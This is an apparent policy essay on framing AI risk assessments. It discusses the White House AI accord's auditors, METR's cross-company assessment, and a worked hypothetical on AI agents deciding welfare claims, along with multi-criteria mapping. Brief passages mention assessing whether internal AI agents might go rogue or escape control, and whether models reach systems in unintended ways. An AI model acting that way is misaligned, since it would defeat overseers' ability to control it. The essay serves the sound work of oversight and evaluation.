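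The last argument is that a fixed list allows comparison over time. If a company asks the same questions about every model, a reader can see whether the danger is growing, and changing the list every year, as a critic might demand, would destroy that record. But the companies have not kept their own lists fixed. OpenAI dropped persuasion after little more than a year, and Anthropic changed two thresholds between one risk report and the next. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the changes to its policy as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable in a policy on such a fast-changing technology, but a company that relies on it can't also claim the benefits of a fixed list.

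An outsider can also set the questions. In a trial for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. It asked about the danger that AI agents working inside these companies might go rogue. All four competitors answered the same questions, which no company's own report can achieve. METR also argued in June that evaluators should examine a whole company at regular intervals and not just each new model at its release, since a company may use a model internally long before selling it. METR's questions reflect its own long-standing worry about AI systems escaping control, and a group worried about fraud would have asked the companies about their customers.

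### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, use an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the reports. On 3 December the White House said that each company would hire its external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

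The published wording gives little detail about the scope of the audits, but the scope it describes is narrow. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the passage, under which auditors assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an auditor with this task can find that a control doesn't work, but not that the company should have put controls elsewhere. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor, and adds that models must not get into technical systems in unintended ways. It doesn't mention manipulation, which Google and OpenAI must assess under the European code that Meta refused to sign.

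Under a voluntary US accord on AI, nobody outside the companies will choose the auditors or their methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet to agree on standards. The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts such arrangements with bank examiners, who are much more independent, and notes that access still depends on company policy.

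The timetable is also odd, because the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, a month after they hire the auditors who will check those controls. An auditor that starts before the deadline could help improve the standards, but would then be auditing some of its own advice, as GAO's outside experts sometimes do.

Anthropic has made more of its arrangements public than the accord requires. It is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. An auditing firm that a company pays, and can replace, would have more reason to accept the company's choice of questions. METR will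 publish the results of its assessments at Anthropic. The accord requires auditors to report to a committee of the company's board, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the findings.

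## How legislatures and independent bodies can commission and read AI assessments

Under the White House accord, auditors will check whether an AI company's controls work as the company intended, but a parliament that commissions its own study can decide what to ask. Suppose a social affairs committee asks its assessment office whether AI agents should decide welfare claims. The office can't answer from evidence alone, because the answer also depends on what the committee wants a welfare system to do. It can narrow the question in at least three defensible ways.

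### Three questions about welfare claims

Sue Mayer, of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, and Andy Stirling, who studies technology policy, faced a similar choice over genetically modified (GM) crops. They point out in *GM crops: good or bad?* (2004) that somebody has to decide whether to ask "Is this safe?" or "What would be safest?"

The office could start with accuracy and ask whether AI agents refuse fewer valid claims than clerks do. If it checked 10,000 comparable decisions by each, it might find 200 wrongful refusals by the agents and 300 by the clerks, as in the earlier welfare example. It might instead find that the agents do worse, or that they do worse only for people with irregular earnings. But this check doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does, and it misses claims that the agents wrongly grant, so software that approved everybody would get a perfect score. The office would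 write: "In 10,000 decisions each in March, the agents, all running one version of the software, wrongly refused 200 claims and the clerks 300. The study did not cover wrongly granted claims or what happened to claimants afterwards."

The office could instead ask which way of deciding claims causes entitled people to lose the fewest weeks of payment. The researchers would then follow each wrongful refusal until somebody corrected it, and would add to the comparison an arrangement in which AI agents draft the decisions and clerks make them.

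| Who decides | Wrongful refusals | Average weeks to correct | Weeks of payment lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| AI agents | 200 | 16 | 3,200 |
| Clerks, from agents' drafts | 220 | 2.5 | 550 |

This design can show that a mixture of agents and clerks does better than either alone, but not whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The office would write, "Claimants lose more time to errors when agents decide alone than when clerks do, unless the ministry corrects the agents' errors within three weeks on average." If corrections took three weeks, claimants would lose 600 weeks to the agents' 200 errors, the same as they lose to the clerks' errors. The committee can then ask the ministry whether it could correct errors that quickly.

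The office could also ask, without mentioning AI, what would prevent the most wrongful refusals for 10 million euros a year. Suppose agents would prevent 100 of the clerks' 300 wrongful refusals, extra clerks would prevent 60, and a shorter application form would prevent 120. Only this question allows the answer that the ministry should spend the money on something other than AI. But the researchers divide their time among three options, so they learn less about how the agents fail, and their figure for the form comes from one regional trial. They would write: "If the regional trial is typical, a shorter form would prevent more wrongful refusals than agents would. If the form's effect is more than a sixth smaller nationally, agents would prevent more."

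None of these studies can settle whether people have a right to a human decision. A committee member who believes they do may reject the agents no matter how few mistakes the agents make. The office can explain what the law requires, but it shouldn't turn the member's belief into a number.

The best question depends on what the committee can still decide. If the ministry has already budgeted for agents and is choosing how to use them, the question about lost weeks will help most. If the budget is still open, the question about 10 million euros is better. The accuracy question is cheap and quick to answer, and the software's maker would probably prefer it.

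### Before the work starts

The office should publish its chosen question with the ones it rejected and a reason for each. For the welfare study, half a page would do. The office might say that it rejected the accuracy question because readers could mistake the answer for a verdict on the whole system, and the spending question because the committee needed a result by June. Anyone who thinks the spending question matters more can then object before the work begins.

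GAO already tells its teams to record what they leave out, and Millstone wants policymakers to publish their framing assumptions. Research on climate engineering (large-scale intervention in the climate to counter global warming) shows why such a record would help. Bellamy, Chilvers and colleagues (2012), in *A review of climate geoengineering appraisals*, found that much of the variation between assessments came from "usually hidden framing effects". When they ran their own appraisal, they published the four criteria they used to reduce a long list of options to 14. Publishing rejected questions mainly helps readers judge the findings, and there is no good evidence yet that it changes them.

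Parliamentary minorities need a way to get their topics studied. The German consensus rule stops a majority from suppressing a minority's topics, but it also lets any group block a topic. A stronger rule would let a minority start a study without anybody's consent. Article 44 of Germany's constitution offers a model, since it obliges the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry when a quarter of its members demand one. An office that can do 12 studies in a round could reserve three for topics that a quarter of the members support. The limit would keep the minority from using up the budget. Letting a minority add one question to a study the majority has ordered would cost even less. In the welfare case, the opposition could add the shorter form to the options. The German office's record suggests that contentious topics still get studied when minorities are protected, but it doesn't suggest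 that this protection changes what researchers find.

The office can also publish a draft scope and take comments for a month, as the EPA did with its list of studies on glyphosate. *Inclusive development and prioritization of review questions in a highly controversial field*, an article on reviews of GM crops, describes a more structured method in which interested parties scored possible questions from 1 to 5 on importance, expert disagreement and public awareness. Keeping these scores separate is useful because a question can be well known even when experts agree on the answer.

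There is some evidence that broader scopes lead to different findings. Critics of Europe's rules on GM crops had demanded that regulators look at changes in farming as well as at the plants, and a revision in 2001 required this. Britain's farm-scale trials, whose first results appeared in 2003, were an example of such research. They compared the effects on wildlife of growing conventional crops and GM crops that can withstand weed killer, which a study of the genetic modification alone would not have done. GM beet and spring oilseed rape were significantly worse for wildlife than the conventional crops, while GM maize was better.

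The trials didn't end the argument over scope. Some scientists said the trials had been designed around the wrong question and should have compared the GM crops with conventionally bred varieties that also withstand weed killer. That comparison would have helped to separate the effect of genetic modification from the effect of the weed killer. But a farmer choosing between a GM crop and the conventional one needed the comparison the trials made. Mayer and Stirling consider the dispute legitimate but not purely scientific.

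### While the study runs

A second team can check whether the first team's design determined the result. The office would give the second team the committee's original letter, but not the first team's question, and ask it to design its own small study. If the first team counts weeks of lost payment, the second may measure fraud, or the clerks' ability to spot errors after a year of approving drafts.

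Researchers in Britain have used a version of this. In a project on the shortage of kidneys for transplant, four panels of twelve London residents assessed possible policies while experts assessed them in parallel. According to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, some policies did clearly better than others despite wide disagreement. *Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change* (Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan, 2014) describes how the climate engineering researchers also ran one strand with specialists and another with members of the public. Across the project, ways of cutting emissions consistently did better than climate engineering. But the same researchers organised both strands, so their design could have influenced the agreement between them. A fully separate second team would be a better check.

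The UN's AI panel could try this without a new mandate, because the United Nations says it is already allowed to form working groups and consult outside experts.

Rerunning the main analysis with different boundaries costs much less than hiring a second team. The welfare study could be rerun with correction times of 4, 8 and 16 weeks for the agents, which give losses of 800, 1,600 and 3,200 weeks. The agents do worse than the clerks in all three cases, so a dispute over whether the true figure is 8 or 16 needn't delay the committee. Sometimes a rerun changes the result a great deal, as it did when ExternE began counting climate change in the cost of coal power. A rerun that changes nothing is also worth reporting, because readers learn which arguments they can ignore.

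The team also needs permission to change the question. Suppose the researchers discover that a third of the people whom the agents wrongly refuse never appeal. Nobody corrects those errors, so the average "weeks to correct" leaves them out and makes the agents look better than they are. The team should be able to ask the committee to count the payments lost over a full year instead. GAO already expects its teams to revise their scope in this way.

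If researchers change the question after seeing some results, they can choose one whose answer they like. To prevent this, the office can date every change, give the reason and answer the original question as well. The committee should have to reply to the researchers within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, or they will stop consulting it.

### Plural and conditional advice

Advisory committees often try to agree on a single text. Stirling, who has served on several, argued in *Keep it complex* (2010) that this is a mistake when knowledge is incomplete. He wants "plural and conditional" advice, in which advisers set out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and state the questions, assumptions and values behind each one.

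Stirling distinguishes four states of knowledge, and a single probability suits only the first. Under risk, advisers know the possible outcomes and can estimate how likely each one is, as with road accidents. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no good basis for the probabilities. Under ambiguity, they disagree about which options, harms or benefits matter. Under ignorance, they can't list what might happen. For example, chemists long thought the gases that damage the ozone layer were harmless.

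The welfare study contains all four. The office can count wrongful refusals and estimate their rate. It knows that claimants may learn to write applications that the agents are more likely to approve, but it can hardly say how likely this is. People disagree about whether a refusal by a machine is a harm in itself. Some effects won't occur to anyone until the system is running.

Stirling also relies on the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a few reasonable conditions in every case. For example, a finance official may rank agents first, then drafts checked by clerks, then clerks alone. An adviser to claimants may prefer drafts, then clerks, then agents. A lawyer may prefer clerks, then agents, and like drafts least because they leave nobody clearly responsible for the decision. Two of the three prefer agents to drafts,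 two prefer drafts to clerks, and two prefer clerks to agents, so the group has no collective favourite, however good the evidence.

Stirling concludes that "definitive" science-based decisions are a contradiction in terms when experts disagree about what matters. He is right about decisions, but the counts of 200 and 300 refusals can still be definitive. Arrow's proof is about combining people's preferences, so it is not a reason to doubt a measurement.

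His best numerical example comes from energy, where he compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different technologies and found that their overlapping ranges could support almost any ranking. This is true when one pools studies from different places with different boundaries. But in nine of the ten sets of estimates that covered coal and wind in one country, wind was clearly cheaper. Plural advice therefore has to report agreement as prominently as disagreement, or readers will conclude that the evidence can support any conclusion.

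The Bank of England's committee on interest rates already publishes its members' differing recommendations with their reasons, and it still sets a rate. In the 2003 British scientific review of GM crops, the panel reported gaps in knowledge and divergent views, and the result was described as "neither a red nor a green light". Stirling, a panel member, thinks this helped supporters and critics work together because neither side had to win. The approach also met opposition, and the panel's minutes record covert attempts to damage Stirling's career. By 2010 the experiment had not been repeated. His account is first-hand, but he was also defending a method he had promoted for years.

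The UN's AI panel chose to publish a single text, although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that readers can't see what the members disagreed about. They also want the panel to explain how it ranked its topics and how many members must agree for a consensus. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism doesn't come from someone opposed to having one. The panel could easily address it. For example, after a sentence on loss of control, it could add how many members thought the evidence weak and why.

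An office should also list what it didn't study next to the findings those omissions affect. The Safety Report listed the topics it had dropped, but only in a footnote, which many readers will have missed.

### Multi-criteria mapping

Multi-criteria mapping is a way to produce plural advice with numbers. People with different views score the same options, each using their own criteria. *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) describes a typical interview, which lasts about two to three hours. Participants consider a set of core options, which everyone must score, and may add others. They choose their criteria and give every option two scores on each, one under pessimistic and one under optimistic assumptions, and explain the scores. Finally, they weight the criteria and look at the resulting ranking. They can go back and change any step, and they can rule out an option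 on principle, whatever its scores.

An option's result is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion. Suppose the finance official gives cost a weight of 0.7 and speed 0.3. For the option of agents deciding alone, the official's pessimistic scores are 40 for cost and 90 for speed, so the result is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90, or 55. With optimistic scores of 90 and 100, it is 93. The claimants' adviser uses wrongful refusals and ease of appeal as criteria instead.

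| Arrangement | Finance official | Claimants' adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agents decide | 55 to 93 | 16 to 58 |
| Clerks decide from agents' drafts | 53 to 63 | 64 to 74 |
| Clerks decide alone | 20 to 33 | 52 to 62 |

These two people share no criterion, yet both rank drafts above clerks alone, even when they score drafts pessimistically and clerks optimistically. Their average scores would hide both this agreement and their dispute over agents. But the agreement disappears if the interviewer adds the lawyer who dislikes shared responsibility. Coburn and colleagues therefore regard the choice of options and participants as the most important part of the method.

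The method's best-known application is a study of GM oilseed rape that Stirling and Mayer carried out in 1998 and 1999, when Britain was arguing fiercely about GM food. The food company Unilever paid for the research. *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer 2001) describes the study. They interviewed twelve prominent people from biotechnology and food firms, government, universities, and environmental and other public-interest groups. Each person scored six ways of growing the crop: organic farming, farming with limited use of pesticides, conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three kinds of regulation.

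The participants added 18 options and used 117 criteria between them. No participant, including those from government and industry, thought the official approval process covered all of their own criteria.

Organic farming did better than the GM options on the environment under a wide range of views, and it tended to do best overall, though with more disagreement. Regulators could not have found this because they asked whether a particular GM crop was acceptable, not which way of farming was preferable. Only the government's advisers preferred voluntary controls on GM crops, the government's policy at the time, to legal ones.

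Stirling and Mayer found that the participants disagreed mostly over which issues to include and how to measure an option's performance. Different weights explained only part of the disagreement, and different views of the technical uncertainties were not the main reason for it. If that holds for AI, a committee that argues only about how to weigh jobs against safety will miss most of the disagreement. The participants were also less polarised than their public statements suggested. One person from the biotechnology industry rated organic farming as highly as any GM option, and one critic accepted that some GM options at their best might match some alternatives at their worst.

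Twelve people can't represent a country, and the researchers picked them. The study can show which views exist and what follows from each, but not how common they are.

The climate engineering project gives the clearest evidence that the method can change a finding. Earlier appraisals had mostly assessed one technique or compared several with each other, using technical criteria such as cost and effectiveness. Injecting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere often came out ahead. Bellamy, Chilvers and colleagues (2013), in *‘Opening up’ geoengineering appraisal*, asked twelve specialists and interested parties to score this technique alongside wind energy, voluntary energy saving and other responses to climate change, using their own criteria. Particle injection did relatively poorly, and climate engineering usually ranked below cutting emissions. The order barely changed between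 pessimistic and optimistic scores. Because the study widened the options, the criteria and the range of participants together, one can't tell which change affected the result.

A European project on obesity had already used the method on a larger scale. Between 2003 and 2006 its researchers interviewed more than 180 people in nine countries about twelve policies.

### Objections to plural advice

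Someone still has to choose the alternative framings, and no procedure can fully overcome this problem. Stirling and Mayer chose the six core options, and the climate researchers chose 14. Participants can correct some of the organisers' choices, as Stirling and Mayer's did when they added 18 options to the original six. Coburn and colleagues also suggest a panel of interested parties to oversee the design. An office could stop adding framings when several in a row make no difference to the result. But people who share an assumption will not think to vary it, so a result that holds under ten framings might still fail under another.

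Plural advice may also be slow and leave a minister unable to decide. A scholar at the Grantham Centre for Sustainable Futures' *Keep it complex?* acknowledged that such exercises may not give policymakers clear answers. Lucivero and colleagues ask whether policymakers should rely on a report that only sets out positions. Civil servants told Stirling that the mapped results on GM crops would be "absolutely no use", but when the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, saw them, she welcomed having the alternatives laid out. One minister's reaction doesn't prove much, but it suggests that officials may underestimate what politicians can handle.

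The GM study took 15 months but only about six person-months of work. Stirling thinks committees could save time by recording their differences instead of negotiating one wording. That seems plausible for the drafting, but a second team or twelve long interviews would still add work. For an urgent request, an office could use only reruns and a published question.

Whether advice that includes several views paralyses decision-makers depends on how the office presents it. A list of five opinions is little help. In the welfare study, the office can instead say that agents deciding alone are worse than clerks if corrections take longer than three weeks, so the minister knows to find out how long corrections take. The Bank of England's committee avoids paralysis because it votes on a fixed date. A parliament votes too, so its advisers don't have to reach a verdict for it.

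The third danger is that weak claims gain the same standing as strong ones. The biologist Kuntz (2012), in *The postmodern assault on science*, asks who will care about scientific findings if all truths are equal. Stirling's proposal covers only reasonable interpretations of the evidence, so it doesn't treat all claims as equal. But someone has to decide which interpretations are reasonable, and multi-criteria mapping offers little help. Interviewers are supposed to challenge participants only so that their reasons are recorded clearly. If a participant gives agents a top score because "software never makes mistakes", the interviewer writes that down, and the score appears beside everyone else's.

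An office that uses the method therefore needs a separate check on the facts, because differences over what matters deserve equal treatment but a claim that has failed a test does not. The office can let the claimants' adviser give wrongful refusals any weight, but it should flag a score that contradicts the 200 errors in the files. It should also say how strong the evidence is for each position, as Tucker and colleagues recommend for the UN panel.

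Interested parties can also use disputes about scope to delay a decision. A software company facing an unwelcome result could demand another comparison, then a test on another group of claimants, then a test of a newer version of its product. Because AI products keep changing, it could repeat the last demand indefinitely. Tobacco companies used similar tactics. Some objections of this kind are justified, however.

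The best way to handle an objection to an assessment's scope is a test that doesn't depend on the objector's motives. The office asks which finding would change under the proposed scope and, if the data exist, reruns the result that way. If the agents still do worse, the work continues and the office publishes the objection with the rerun. If the result changes, the objection was worth the time. Where the data don't exist, the committee has to decide whether to wait, and it should consider the harm of waiting. If the current system wrongly refuses 300 claims a month and a better one would prevent 80 of those refusals, a six-month delay means 480 wrongful refusals that could have been prevented. A single comment period, with a closing date and declarations of interest, would also discourage people from saving their objections for the end.

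### Questions for a legislator with a finished AI risk assessment

Few legislators will have commissioned the assessments they receive, and many will come from companies, sometimes with an outside review attached. They can still ask:

- What exactly was the question, and which answers did it rule out? A report on which safeguards an AI system needs can't conclude that nobody should use it.
- What did the authors compare the system with? An earlier model, a trained person and no service at all can lead to three different verdicts.
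- Which people, places, years and kinds of harm did they count, and who would appear if they had drawn the line more widely?
- Who chose the question, the experts and the tests, and could anyone with an interest in the result stop or cut the report?
- If the danger were real, how likely is it that these methods would have found it? When the authors can't say, "no evidence of harm" tells the reader very little.
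- Which assumption, if changed, would reverse the main finding, and did the authors try changing it? For results from computer models, STEPS Centre's *A manifesto for models* (2020) also advises modellers to avoid spurious precision, so a figure such as 12.37% calls for an explanation.
- Where did the authors or reviewers disagree, and how strong was the evidence on each side?
- Which version of the system did they test, and when? If the company has replaced it since, which findings still apply?
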